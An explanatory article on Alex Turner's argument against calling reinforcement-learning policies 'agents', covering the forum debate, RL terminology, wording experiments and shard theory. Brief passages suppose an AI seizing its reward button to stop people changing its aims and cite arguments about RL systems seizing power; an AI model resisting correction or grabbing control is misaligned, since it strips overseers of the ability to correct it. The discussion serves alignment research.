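# Alex Turner's warning against calling reinforcement-learning policies "agents"

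## What did Turner object to, and why?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training AI systems, in which an algorithm scores what a system does and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* (2023), the researcher Alex Turner argued that people who study the risks of AI should stop calling systems trained this way "agents". The word suggests that a trained system plans and pursues goals, but researchers still have to investigate whether it does.

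Turner had spent years using the vocabulary he criticised. When he appeared on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), he was a graduate student under Prasad Tadepalli at Oregon State University, and his research analysed AI agents through the range of goals they can achieve. He later joined Google DeepMind, according to *Alex Turner*, a biography published by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It also lists his theorems on power-seeking and his part in shard theory, an account of how human values form. Turner says on his forum profile that his views are not Google's.

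The essay came out of a May 2023 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosts much writing on AI risk. A writer called Max H had published a post about Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", which claimed that "deep reinforcement learning agents" would not come to value their reward signal above all else. Max H agreed, but preferred the narrower claim that running a policy trained with current RL methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. He also wanted writers to distinguish the training method, the resulting policy, and the running system that feeds the policy inputs and carries out its outputs. Turner replied that he had been imprecise about this himself and planned to write a post soon against using "agents" for "policy networks". That post was online by 12 June 2023, when a comment elsewhere on the forum linked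 to it. By his own account, Turner had then been trying to drop the word for about a month.

### From a network to a policy

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training sets. Developers usually begin training a language model with self-supervised training. An algorithm gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable.

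RL can train a system without correct text to copy. The system produces an output, some procedure assigns that output a number, called the reward, and the algorithm uses the reward to compute a change in the parameters. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to the question "What is 17 times 6?" A checking program gives 1 to every answer that ends in 102 and 0 to the rest. A policy-gradient algorithm, the usual kind for language models, then adjusts the parameters to make answers like the successful ones more probable. The same method can train a walking robot, with sensor readings as its observations, motor commands as its actions, and the distance covered as its reward.

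Turner prefers the word "policy" for what remains when training stops. The trained neural network, called the *policy network*, takes in an observation and outputs a raw score for each possible action. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the actions are the possible next tokens. Whoever runs the model must add a sampling rule that uses the scores to choose an action. Together, the network and the rule determine the *policy*, which is the mapping from each observation to a probability for every possible action.

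A small example shows why the sampling rule belongs in the definition. Take the prompt "I love", and pretend that only three tokens can follow it: "dogs", "cats" and "rain". The network gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The standard conversion from scores *z* to probabilities is

p(token) = exp(*z*/*T*) ÷ (the sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all tokens),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. At *T* = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "dogs" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 0.665. A lower temperature widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a chosen total, drops the others and rescales. With a total of 0.9 it keeps "dogs" and "cats", which come to 0.910 between them.

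| Sampling rule | "dogs" | "cats" | "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Always take the highest score | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows use the same network, but each row belongs to a different policy. A complete policy has a row like this for every prompt the model could receive.

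The table doesn't show how the network arrived at 2, 1 and 0. Its parameters might hold little more than a record of which words tend to follow "I love", or they might implement a procedure that works out where each continuation would lead several sentences later and favours the one that serves some end. Both could yield the same probabilities, and the word "policy" covers either case. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, defines a policy as roughly a mapping from perceived states to actions, which may be a lookup table or may involve extensive computation such as a search.

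### The argument

Turner's interest in all this is practical. He thinks that agentic systems account for most of the risk of human extinction from AI, so he wants to know which training procedures produce them. By "agentic cognition" he means such things as internal planning, goal-directedness and situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in). His case against the label has four steps:

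1. Whether a particular trained policy has agentic cognition is an open question about its internal workings.
2. To call the policy an "agent" is to suggest that it has.
3. Researchers adopted the label before anyone had studied that question for the large networks now in use.
4. The label is therefore no evidence that RL produces agentic cognition, and anyone who has treated it as evidence should revise their view.

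Turner compares calling a reinforcement-learning policy an "agent" to "a detective randomly calling one of the suspects 'criminal.'" The suspect may well be guilty, but the detective has decided this before investigating and will then interpret the rest of the evidence in that light.

Turner considers "agentic" a fair description of a policy if its computation consists of searching a few steps ahead for ways to bring about something the network represents internally as a goal. His example of such a goal is the number of diamonds the network predicts will be present. But researchers first have to learn that the policy does this, for instance by finding out how it works. His closing advice sets a somewhat lower standard, a "specific reason to think the policy is agentic", which behavioural evidence could presumably meet without anyone examining the network's internals. He does not discuss the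 difference between the two standards, which matters in practice because researchers can observe what a large model does much more easily than they can trace its computations.

To show how much the word may influence people's judgment, Turner asks which kinds of training are more likely to produce a network that plans internally, if the architecture is fixed (say, a language model with 48 layers). In early 2022, he writes, he would have answered "RL" without hesitation. He then asks for the mechanism. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, changes a network's parameters in many small steps, and so does self-supervised training on a large collection of web pages. He asks why PPO's steps should add up to planning machinery if the self-supervised steps don't. There may be a good answer, but it would have to concern what the updates do to the network, and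 calling PPO "RL" doesn't explain that. Turner makes the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of tuning a language model on people's preferences. If RLHF makes models more agentic, that is an empirical finding, which can't be deduced from the algorithm's name.

Turner did not deny that RL produces agents, and he leaned towards the view that it ties abilities from earlier training together into goal pursuit. He gave five considerations for this view, marked three of them as "not strong evidence", and asked readers to keep the guess separate from his point about words. He also warned against the opposite mistake, since a reader who associates agency with RL may conclude that a model trained only by self-supervision is safe. He argued that a future model of that kind (he named GPT-5, then hypothetical) could seek power regardless of what researchers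 had called their systems decades earlier.

Turner advises readers to say "policy" unless they have a specific reason to say "agent", and to put much less weight on the common idea that RL "creates agents". He claims the main benefit is to a person's own thinking, so readers can make the change without waiting for others. When a commenter accused him of demanding that a neighbouring field change its practices, Turner replied that he had made no such demand. He said he would like RL researchers to change their terms but did not expect to succeed in persuading them. He also reported that his own switch had caused no communication problems, though that is one person's experience over one month.

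### Where the word came from

Turner says that researchers called policies "agents" as early as 1995, and cites the first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He is right about the period but imprecise about the usage. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. They then sort agents by how they choose what to do. A "simple reflex agent" follows fixed "if this, do that" rules, while a "goal-based agent" considers where its actions will lead, so in their scheme the word "agent" alone does not imply planning.

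They also don't treat "policy" and "agent" as synonyms. An agent is a program together with the machinery that runs it, and a policy is an assignment of actions to states, which an agent can follow. In later editions, they state explicitly that a policy describes a simple reflex agent. The book therefore supports Turner's claim that the label carried no information about planning, but gives less support to his suggestion that its authors applied the label to the policy itself.

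Sutton and Barto's textbook gives Turner's objection better support. They define the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. In a footnote, they say they use "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineers' terms "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal" because their terms mean something to a wider audience. The mathematics is the same under either set of terms, and it is hard to imagine anyone concluding from the word "controller" that trained networks have aims of their own. Their definition also requires the agent to be a learner, so applying "agent" to a language model whose parameters no longer change already stretches the term.

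RL researchers have, however, written more about goals than Turner's account suggests. Sutton and Barto write that all RL agents have explicit goals, and they describe their subject as the whole problem of a goal-directed agent in an uncertain environment. The position paper *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes RL as a good candidate for a complete paradigm for "the science of intelligent agents" because RL considers that whole problem. So it would be wrong to say that "agent" entered RL with no thought of goals, but these goals are part of the problem statement. The researcher writes down a reward function and defines success as collecting a lot of reward, much as the composer of a chess problem stipulates "White to mate in two" without any theory of how the solver will think. It is a separate question whether a network that does well on the problem contains a goal, and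 whether that goal is the one in the problem statement. Using the word "agent" for both the problem's agent and the trained network makes it easier for a reader to confuse the two kinds of goal without noticing.

Max H, commenting on Turner's post, suggested another origin for the usage. He guessed that RL researchers adopted the term because people can often predict what a trained system will do by treating it as an agent and ignoring its internal workings. He had no documents to cite, but the guess fits Russell and Norvig's definition, which depends on how one can *view* a thing. It also does not undermine Turner's conclusion, because many different internal mechanisms could produce behaviour that people can predict this way.

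Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, made the sharpest challenge to the history in reply to a later version of the claim. In March 2024 Turner asked whether RL researchers of the 1990s had analysed the effect of PPO on the huge language models of 2026 before they began to say that RL trains agents to maximize reward, and answered, "Of course not." Another commenter pointed out that PPO dates only from 2017. Gwern considered this a quibble, since PPO is a fairly small variation on REINFORCE, an algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992. Gwern objected instead to the portrayal of the earlier researchers as not having thought about the matter.

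According to gwern, many of these researchers were discussing model-based RL, in which a system learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Others hoped to get to such systems through model-free RL, which strengthens whatever has worked, without an explicit model for planning. gwern noted that Williams himself was less interested in using REINFORCE directly on RL tasks than in getting a learning signal through components that standard training methods could not handle, a technique that could help train larger systems with their own internal models. Evolution was an encouraging precedent, since a simple process of selection had produced animals that learn, and eventually some that plan. gwern conceded that this reasoning was "handwavy" and left the step from mouse to human unexplained. Still, gwern could not think of anyone who had expected human-level AI from model-free RL with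 no planning anywhere in the system.

gwern's objection fairly corrects any suggestion that early RL researchers had no view about planning. It is weaker against Turner's argument about the label. gwern names nobody who chose the word "agent" because of such a view, and a hope that planning would one day emerge is not a finding about what policy-gradient updates do to a pretrained language model. The objection has more force as a reason, unrelated to vocabulary, for associating RL with planning, since many people in the field were trying to build planners.

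### What the name proves and whom it misled

Turner's essay draws two conclusions, which need different kinds of support. The first is that the name "agent" proves nothing about what goes on inside a trained network. This holds up well and doesn't depend much on who wrote what in 1995. Even if a committee had weighed every available consideration before choosing "agent", one could cite those considerations directly, and the name would add no further evidence. Sutton and Barto's footnote makes the conclusion easier to defend, because the reason it gives for choosing the term has no bearing on what happens inside a network.

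Turner's other conclusion is that the name has misled people into believing too firmly that RL produces agents. The support for this is thin and mostly anecdotal. Turner offers himself as an example. Throughout his doctorate he accepted that RL tends to create agents and supervised learning does not, and he had seen nobody question the terminology. At the time of writing, he was still trying to undo conclusions he had drawn from it. One commenter described a meeting in Oxford between a deep-learning laboratory and AI safety researchers, where a doctoral student had taken RL to be a prerequisite for agency. The commenter thought the vocabulary might be to blame, and added that several people in the room were able to clear the matter up.

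In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner recalls that prominent thinkers in 2022 confidently predicted disaster from systems that optimize for reward, and that they seemed to assume this would follow from the definition of RL. His example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities", a widely read list of reasons to expect AI to end badly. If he reads them correctly, they did treat a factual question as a matter of definition. But their assumption was about reward, so the word "reward" is at least as likely as "agent" to have caused the mistake.

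A researcher who was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021 answered the March 2024 post by listing other reasons people gave at the time for thinking of RL systems as optimizers. Some studied idealized agents because perfect behaviour is easier to reason about than imperfect behaviour. Others expected powerful future systems to be closer to the ideal than current ones were. And the celebrated results of the mid-2010s, such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, came from systems with a component that searched for actions to maximize a learned objective, so it was natural to expect later systems to have one too. The researcher granted that wording played some part, since "optimizing for", "optimized for" and "optimal for" are easy to confuse in conversation.

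Nobody in these exchanges offered a controlled comparison, such as describing the same trained network to two groups of readers, as an "agent" to one and a "policy" to the other, and asking both how likely the network is to plan. Without such evidence, Turner's remark that his readers have "probably overupdated" is a guess, plausible for those who absorbed the idea from textbooks as he did. Readers who came to the same belief by studying AlphaGo's search have much less reason to revise it.

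## Is "policy" a better word than "agent"?

"Policy" isn't necessarily a better word, even if "agent" misleads people. Many of the commenters who objected to Turner's post accepted part of his complaint, but they disagreed with him and with one another about what "agent" should apply to and whether changing the word was worth the trouble.

### What could be an agent

Max H thought Turner had understated the problem. He wrote that calling a policy an agent is "a type error, and not just misleading". A policy is only a function, and a function does nothing until someone computes it. A system might be an agent if it runs the policy repeatedly, feeds it observations from a real or simulated environment, and carries out the actions it selects. He compared the policy to the source code of an advanced AI, which is only a description until a computer executes it. When another commenter likened an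 unrun policy to a sleeping agent, Max H answered that a sleeping person still has running processes and senses that can wake them.

Turner had not thought of this distinction before and wasn't sure it was worth making. He considered calling the running system a "trained system" or an "embodiment" and found neither name quite right. The distinction is sound, but it leaves his main question open, because whether a running system plans depends on what its network computes. It helps more in judging how much damage a system could do. The same policy could do far more damage if a developer connects it to a program that makes bank payments than if they connect it to a screen that displays its text.

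A later reviewer of the post agreed that Turner had a valid point but thought he took it too far. The reviewer complained that the post never discusses in any detail what an agent is, and offered two definitions. The first defines an agent by how it works, as a system that learns models of its environment, uses them to plan towards a goal, and carries out the plans. The second considers only results and defines an agent as a system that effectively pursues a goal in an unknown environment, so it must do well in many different environments.

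The reviewer argued that, by either definition, the whole learning algorithm is a better candidate for the word "agent" than the policy it produces. A model-based algorithm learns a model of its environment, and a model-free one might do so implicitly. It then produces a plan, namely the policy, which takes effect when it runs. The frozen policy meets the first definition only if it can learn a new task from experience in its input, without any change to its parameters, and the reviewer thought it far from obvious that policies can do this. The algorithm also fits the second definition better. If a robot learns to walk on dry floors and its developers then fix its parameters, it may fall on ice in the same way every time, whereas an algorithm that kept learning might adapt. The reviewer added that even a system that keeps learning can fail in unfamiliar conditions, but concluded that RL and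 agency are more directly linked than Turner implied.

This is a good argument against treating the link as an accident of naming, and it also supports Turner's advice about the trained policy. But if the argument is right, the agency is in a process that, for a language model with fixed parameters, ends before the public uses the model, so anyone worried about what the finished model will do still has to study the model.

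The reviewer's definitions have no special authority within RL either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process (a formal description of states, actions and rewards), but no standard model of an agent. According to another commenter, LessWrong's reference page for "agent" described an entity that perceives its environment and acts to maximize its utility. Someone who learned the word there would read much more into "RL agent" than someone who learned it from Russell and Norvig, whose definition covers a thermostat.

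### Systems built around a network

"Policy" is also ambiguous, as one commenter illustrated with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network receives a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A separate tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Engineers already call the part that outputs move probabilities the "policy network". The commenter thought it would confuse people to also use "policy" for the whole process from board to move, which includes the search.

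Another commenter replied that both are policies. Suppose the network alone assigns a 60% probability to capturing a pawn and 30% to retreating, but the search finds that the capture loses a queen three moves later. The network alone will usually capture, while the network with search will retreat. These are two ways of acting, built from the same parameters. The commenter quoted Sutton and Barto, who allow a policy to involve search and describe planning as computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. The commenter admitted finding no such use of the word in a quick look through the AlphaZero paper.

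The reply is right about the definition, but it shows that writers who switch to "policy" must still specify which policy they mean. Turner's advice also permits calling AlphaZero an "agent". Programmers wrote its search, so we know that the complete system looks ahead without having to examine the network.

Commercial usage has since added another sense, in which an "AI agent" is usually a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students' trust in a general-purpose agent, distinguishes systems that recommend or inform from systems that act, for instance by sending an email or modifying a file.

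For example, a user might ask a simple mail assistant to move Thursday's meeting to next week. The assistant's program gives the model this request and a list of three tools, which read the calendar, search the mailbox and send email. The model outputs a request for the calendar in a format the program recognises. The program fetches the calendar, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This time the model outputs an email proposing Tuesday at ten, and the program sends it. On the next pass the model outputs a short report for the user with no tool request, so the loop stops. The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

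| Sense of "agent" | Does the mail assistant qualify? |
|---|---|
| Anything one can view as perceiving and acting (Russell and Norvig) | Yes |
| The learner and decision maker (Sutton and Barto) | Not strictly, because its parameters are fixed |
| A system that learns a model, plans with it and acts (the review) | Only if it can learn and plan from the text it receives |
| A system that reaches a goal in many unknown environments (the review) | Only tests in unfamiliar settings could show this |
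| A system that plans internally towards a goal it represents (Turner) | Unknown without evidence about the model |
| A model in a loop with tools (current products) | Yes |

The last row doesn't depend on how the model was trained. If a developer swapped in a model with only self-supervised training, and it produced usable tool requests, the product would still be an "agent". The loop lets a system pursue a task over many steps, which matters for safety, but it doesn't show whether RL gave the network goals. "Policy" would also be an awkward name for the product, since buyers care about the tools and permissions as much as the model. Max H's distinction between the policy and the running system fits this case better than Turner's single replacement word.

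The new sense also brings stronger associations. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Peter Krass reports on a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said they already presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization or work charts.

### The cost of changing words

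The commenter who raised AlphaZero leaned towards keeping "agent" and correcting its associations as they come up. The commenter thought it was normal, in a productive conversation, to point out that an RL agent doesn't necessarily plan towards goals and may be closer to a collection of reactions to particular situations. The commenter also thought that changing widely used terminology has very large downsides. Turner replied that each reader could switch terms alone, without coordination, which he considered better than asking everyone to change or constantly reminding one another. He added this advice to the post.

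That answer makes the change easier but limits its benefit. Changing vocabulary privately may help the person who does it, but a student who opens a standard textbook will still find "agent" on nearly every page. The commenter's explicit warning is probably more useful to that student than a text that silently avoids the word.

Another commenter called the proposal needlessly pedantic and compared it to telling biologists not to say "matrix" because mathematicians use the word for an array of numbers. The commenter also objected that in multi-agent RL, where researchers study several decision makers in one environment, the agents may all share a policy. Ten warehouse robots that run the same network are ten agents with one policy, so replacing "agent" with "policy" would make the description false. Turner's reply did not address this example. The example is correct, but it counts only against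 replacing the word mechanically, since "ten robots running one policy" is clear without the word "agent".

### Replacing "reward" and "optimal"

In an appendix, Turner proposed two more changes. He prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests something pleasurable that the policy will seek out. He would also replace "optimal policy" with "reinforcement-maximizing policy", because "optimal" makes a policy sound good and implies that people ought to optimize the reinforcement function. He conceded that "reinforcement function" is somewhat nonstandard and needs explaining, although one commenter had seen it in a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell.

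A commenter who tried the first substitution soon had trouble with negative reward. In behavioural psychology, "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant, as when a car stops beeping once the driver fastens the seat belt. Calling a reward of −1 "negative reinforcement" would therefore suggest the opposite of what the algorithm does. Psychologists call the intended effect "punishment", but that word has the same emotional associations as "reward". Turner agreed that "reward" was hard to avoid here.

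The same commenter found "reinforcement-maximizing" slightly odd, because "reinforcement" suggests an update and the policy in question is one that has stopped changing. The arithmetic of a common policy-gradient update shows why this is more than a matter of taste:

change in parameters = α × (*r* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(action | observation).

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is a baseline such as the average reward, α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the action more probable. Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem, and three are right and score 1 while the other five score 0. The average is 0.375, so each right answer has a weight of 0.625 in the update and each wrong one has a weight of −0.375. If all eight are right, every weight is zero and the parameters don't change. A policy that always earns the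 maximum reward therefore receives no reinforcement. "Reinforcement" is a better name for the difference *r* − *b* than for the reward itself. The standard term for that difference is "advantage", which Turner also regards as suggestive.

### Suggestive names

In February 2024, Turner extended his complaint to much of the vocabulary of AI safety and machine learning, including "agents", "reward", "optimal", "utility", "power-seeking" and "optimization pressure". He based his criticism on a 1976 memo by the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had criticized his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". McDermott argued that a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate, and may mislead himself and others.

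McDermott's remedy was to give the loop a meaningless name like "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* repeats an example in which a program stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. This looks like knowledge, but if "state of mind" becomes "G1073", the program records only that happiness is a G1073. The test also works on claims about RL. Renaming the terms in the plausible-sounding claim "The agent will protect its goals" gives "The G0034 will protect its G0035", which prompts a reader to ask what these things are and why one would protect the other.

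Turner's case is harder than McDermott's because a researcher can't check the word "agent" by reading the parameters of a large network, which nobody writes by hand. McDermott's colleagues had written their programs and could read the code behind a flattering name.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found that the habit had survived. She observed that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. A high score on a "reading comprehension" test then leads to headlines about computers that read better than people.

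Turner went further and wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk "comes down to a set of subtle ...". The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that this was a separate and much stronger claim. He thought the relevant people already agreed that the terms were suggestive, and that they did little harm once someone had done enough technical work to think about the actual process. As a test, he chose Ajeya Cotra's argument about how a system trained with RL might come to seize power. Turner replied that Cotra relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without it she would find it harder to justify singling out particular guesses about which goals a system will pursue. Greenblatt disagreed, saying that the argument still stands if "reward" is replaced with a phrase for whatever led to reinforcement during training.

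Greenblatt's substitution is the right kind of test because it examines a specific argument instead of guessing what readers are thinking. Another commenter recommended a similar approach to disputes in general, suggesting that people translate a suspicious term and object only if the reasoning then fails. A third pointed out that Turner's own translations are long (for "optimal" he offered "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations") and use up working memory that people need for the argument. Turner agreed that the phrase was impractical in conversation, but not in private thought. He had already argued in his essay that the mind can compress such a phrase into a single concept.

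*NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-processing researchers talk to journalists, notes that specialists read some of their terms as unrelated to cognition, while other people may take them to mean that a system can think or understand.

### Experiments on wording

The six experiments below bear on whether human-like descriptions change what people believe about AI, but none compared "agent" with "policy" or asked AI researchers how likely a network is to plan.

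Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. Participants then rated, on a scale from one to seven, how much such models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions. The companion group averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. A second experiment with 604 people reproduced the effect on beliefs, but the videos did not change how much participants relied on a model's answers overall. The companion video explicitly argued for seeing models as social partners, so a single noun would probably have an even smaller effect.

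Trust seems less sensitive to wording. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) gave 954 people either human-like or plain descriptions of fictitious products and found no overall difference in which ones they trusted. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), the system's task mattered far more than its name. Average fairness ratings for "AI" were 3.00 when it evaluated workers and 5.62 when it assigned them work, compared with 3.41 and 5.89 for an "automated system".

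Two other teams compared "agent" with "tool" more directly. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an art-making AI to some participants as a tool in an artist's hands and to others as an artist in its own right. The second group saw the AI as more human-like, and held it more responsible for the result and the human artist less so. But the "agent" description also had the AI taking independent actions, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effect of the language from that of the behaviour.

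Emma Wiles and her colleagues gave managers the same five documents, all containing errors, and attributed them to an unnamed AI tool, a human called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3. Bedard et al. (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, had registered the design in advance, with error detection among the outcomes. Krass reports that, across 813 usable responses, the differences between the groups were generally too small to be statistically significant. Among managers whose organizations already had "AI employees", those who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the tool's. This subgroup result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the overall comparison showed little difference.

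*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) gives some support to the reply that experts discount suggestive words. In the study, 122 students read one of two accounts of a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put people in hospital. One account said the chatbot "made an error when it recommended" a home cure, and the other said the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The two groups held the AI almost equally responsible, at 49.9 and 49.1 on a 100-point scale. In a statistical model, the first wording raised the AI's share of responsibility among students with little experience of AI, but not among those with more (*p* = 0.032). The students rated their own experience at only about 20 out of 100 on average, so those with "more experience" were still well short of expert.

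## Does reinforcement learning train systems to want reward?

RL need not produce a system that wants reward, but experiments from 2026 show that it can push language models toward wanting it. Turner argued the first point in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he questioned the term "reward" as he later questioned "agent". Textbooks describe RL as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal, and many readers conclude that the trained system will itself try to maximize that signal. Turner had believed this too, but he came to think that it doesn't follow from what the algorithms do.

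### What the reward does

REINFORCE, the ancestor of today's policy-gradient algorithms, changes a network's parameters θ after an action by the rule

θ ← θ + α·*R*·∇log π(*a*|*s*).

This is the update from the previous section without the baseline. As before, α is the step size, *R* is the reward, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*.

Take a policy that chooses between two actions and has only two parameters, the raw scores (logits) of the actions. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. Suppose the policy picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, with α = 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 for the chosen action's logit and −0.5 for the other, so the logits become 0.5 and −0.5. The first action now has a probability of

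1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

Rewarding the same action a second time would raise its probability to 0.82. If the first reward had been 2, the logits would have moved twice as far and the probability would have gone straight to 0.88. If the first reward had been 0, neither would have changed.

The reward appears only in the training algorithm, where it sets the size of the step. The policy never receives it as an input, and neither logit represents it. Turner describes reward as "chisel[ing] cognitive grooves" into a network. He first said that it strengthens whatever computations came before it, but withdrew that claim in November 2022 because policy-gradient updates don't do this in general. His corrected claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

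In 2023 he also limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. Some of the older warnings he opposed concerned other algorithms. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, for instance, described RL programs that learn to estimate how much future reward each state will bring. A program that acts on such estimates is tied to reward much more closely than the two logits are.

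The arithmetic shows that a policy can earn reward without representing it, but a large network might still represent it. If a network already contains computations that predict what will earn reward and act on the prediction, the same rule can strengthen them too.

### The trash collector

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. The definition is about what a system chooses, so a system could meet it without explicitly representing reward.

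In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI to collect trash. Whenever the AI puts trash in a bin, the person presses a button that triggers a training update. The AI's network is presumably processing trash, bins and arm movements as it works, so the updates strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the centre of view, grab it". Later the AI learns what the button does. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, since no update has reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button. An AI that steers towards clean rooms could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and so collect less trash, which gives it a reason to leave the button alone.

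Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, pointed out that such an AI might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its aims. It would then be seeking power rather than reward, though the person holding the button may be in just as much danger.

Some theorems guarantee that certain RL algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, enough rounds of this would produce a policy of travelling there to take it. Turner replies that real systems don't meet the theorems' conditions. An AI that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself, so a sensible one never explores enough for the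 guarantee to apply.

### Does selecting for reward produce a desire for it?

A simpler argument, which many people find persuasive, is that training selects policies that earn high reward, so it should eventually select policies that want reward. Turner answers that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that animals aim to pass on as many genes as possible, because evolution selected them for passing on their genes. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a maze-running AI earns reward only at the exit, and the exit is the only red object in the maze, then training favours seeking reward, exits and red things equally.

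This reply works for one maze, but it weakens as training becomes more varied. If training includes mazes with blue exits and red decoys, a policy that seeks red things scores worse. If it also includes sonnets, arithmetic and computer programs, few things except a good score accompany reward in every task. A researcher who assessed Turner's ideas in December 2022 made this objection, and expected sufficiently broad training to favour systems that directly pursue some representation of reward. Turner had noticed this possibility in his essay and answered that broad training selects equally hard for systems that simply do each of the rewarded activities. That is true, but such a system needs a separate motive for each activity, while a reward-seeker needs only one. Developers now train language models with RL on a very wide range of tasks, so the objection applies more strongly to these models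 than to the trash collector.

### Shard theory

Shard theory is Turner's account of what reward does produce. He and Pope published it in September 2022 as a theory of human values, and hoped it would also apply to AI systems. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has shaped and that is active only in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward centre. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After many such occasions, the person has a "friendship shard", which inclines them to see the friend whenever they can. The person cares about the friend, even though reward shaped the shard.

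On this view, a trained system is more like a collection of such influences than a single planner with one goal. Some shards may be little more than reflexes, while others may plan. The theory's proponents expect the planning shards to gain control over time. Being an agent would then be a matter of degree.

The main criticism of shard theory is that nobody has defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. The December 2022 assessment, which was otherwise sympathetic, listed fixing this as a priority. Without a definition, almost any behaviour that varies with context can count as support for the theory. Turner later looked for experimental evidence, including in a maze-solving network. Others objected that the theory poorly explains why many human values are heritable and neglects how a coherent agent would arise from a collection of shards. Turner has become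 less committed to planning an AI's training around its shards. In a later review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, he wrote that he expected the most influential AIs to be language models with tools, whose networks would not be intrinsically agentic.

### A frozen network that follows the reward

gwern disputed Turner's thesis even for the algorithms to which Turner had limited it, using an example credited to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. A two-armed bandit is a slot machine with two levers. At first the left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. Someone uses REINFORCE to train a plain network, which takes no input and outputs a choice of arm. It learns to pull left. Training then stops, and the payouts swap.

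The plain network keeps pulling left and getting no reward. Even if training resumes, it adapts slowly, because a left pull now has a reward of 0 and the update rule therefore changes nothing. If the network pulls left 99% of the time, it will take about 100 pulls on average to try the right arm and get a reward that the algorithm can reinforce. gwern agreed that reward is not the optimization target of *this* network.

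Suppose someone now trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on the same bandit with repeated swaps. The algorithm is the same, but the network receives the history of its rewards as input. After training, its parameters are frozen and the arms swap again. The network pulls the wrong arm perhaps five times, earns nothing, and then abruptly switches to the other. According to gwern, it has learned the equivalent of a statistical model of the machine, including how likely a swap is, and changes arms once the evidence of a swap is strong enough. A model-free algorithm has produced a policy that behaves like a model-based one and follows the reward with no further training.

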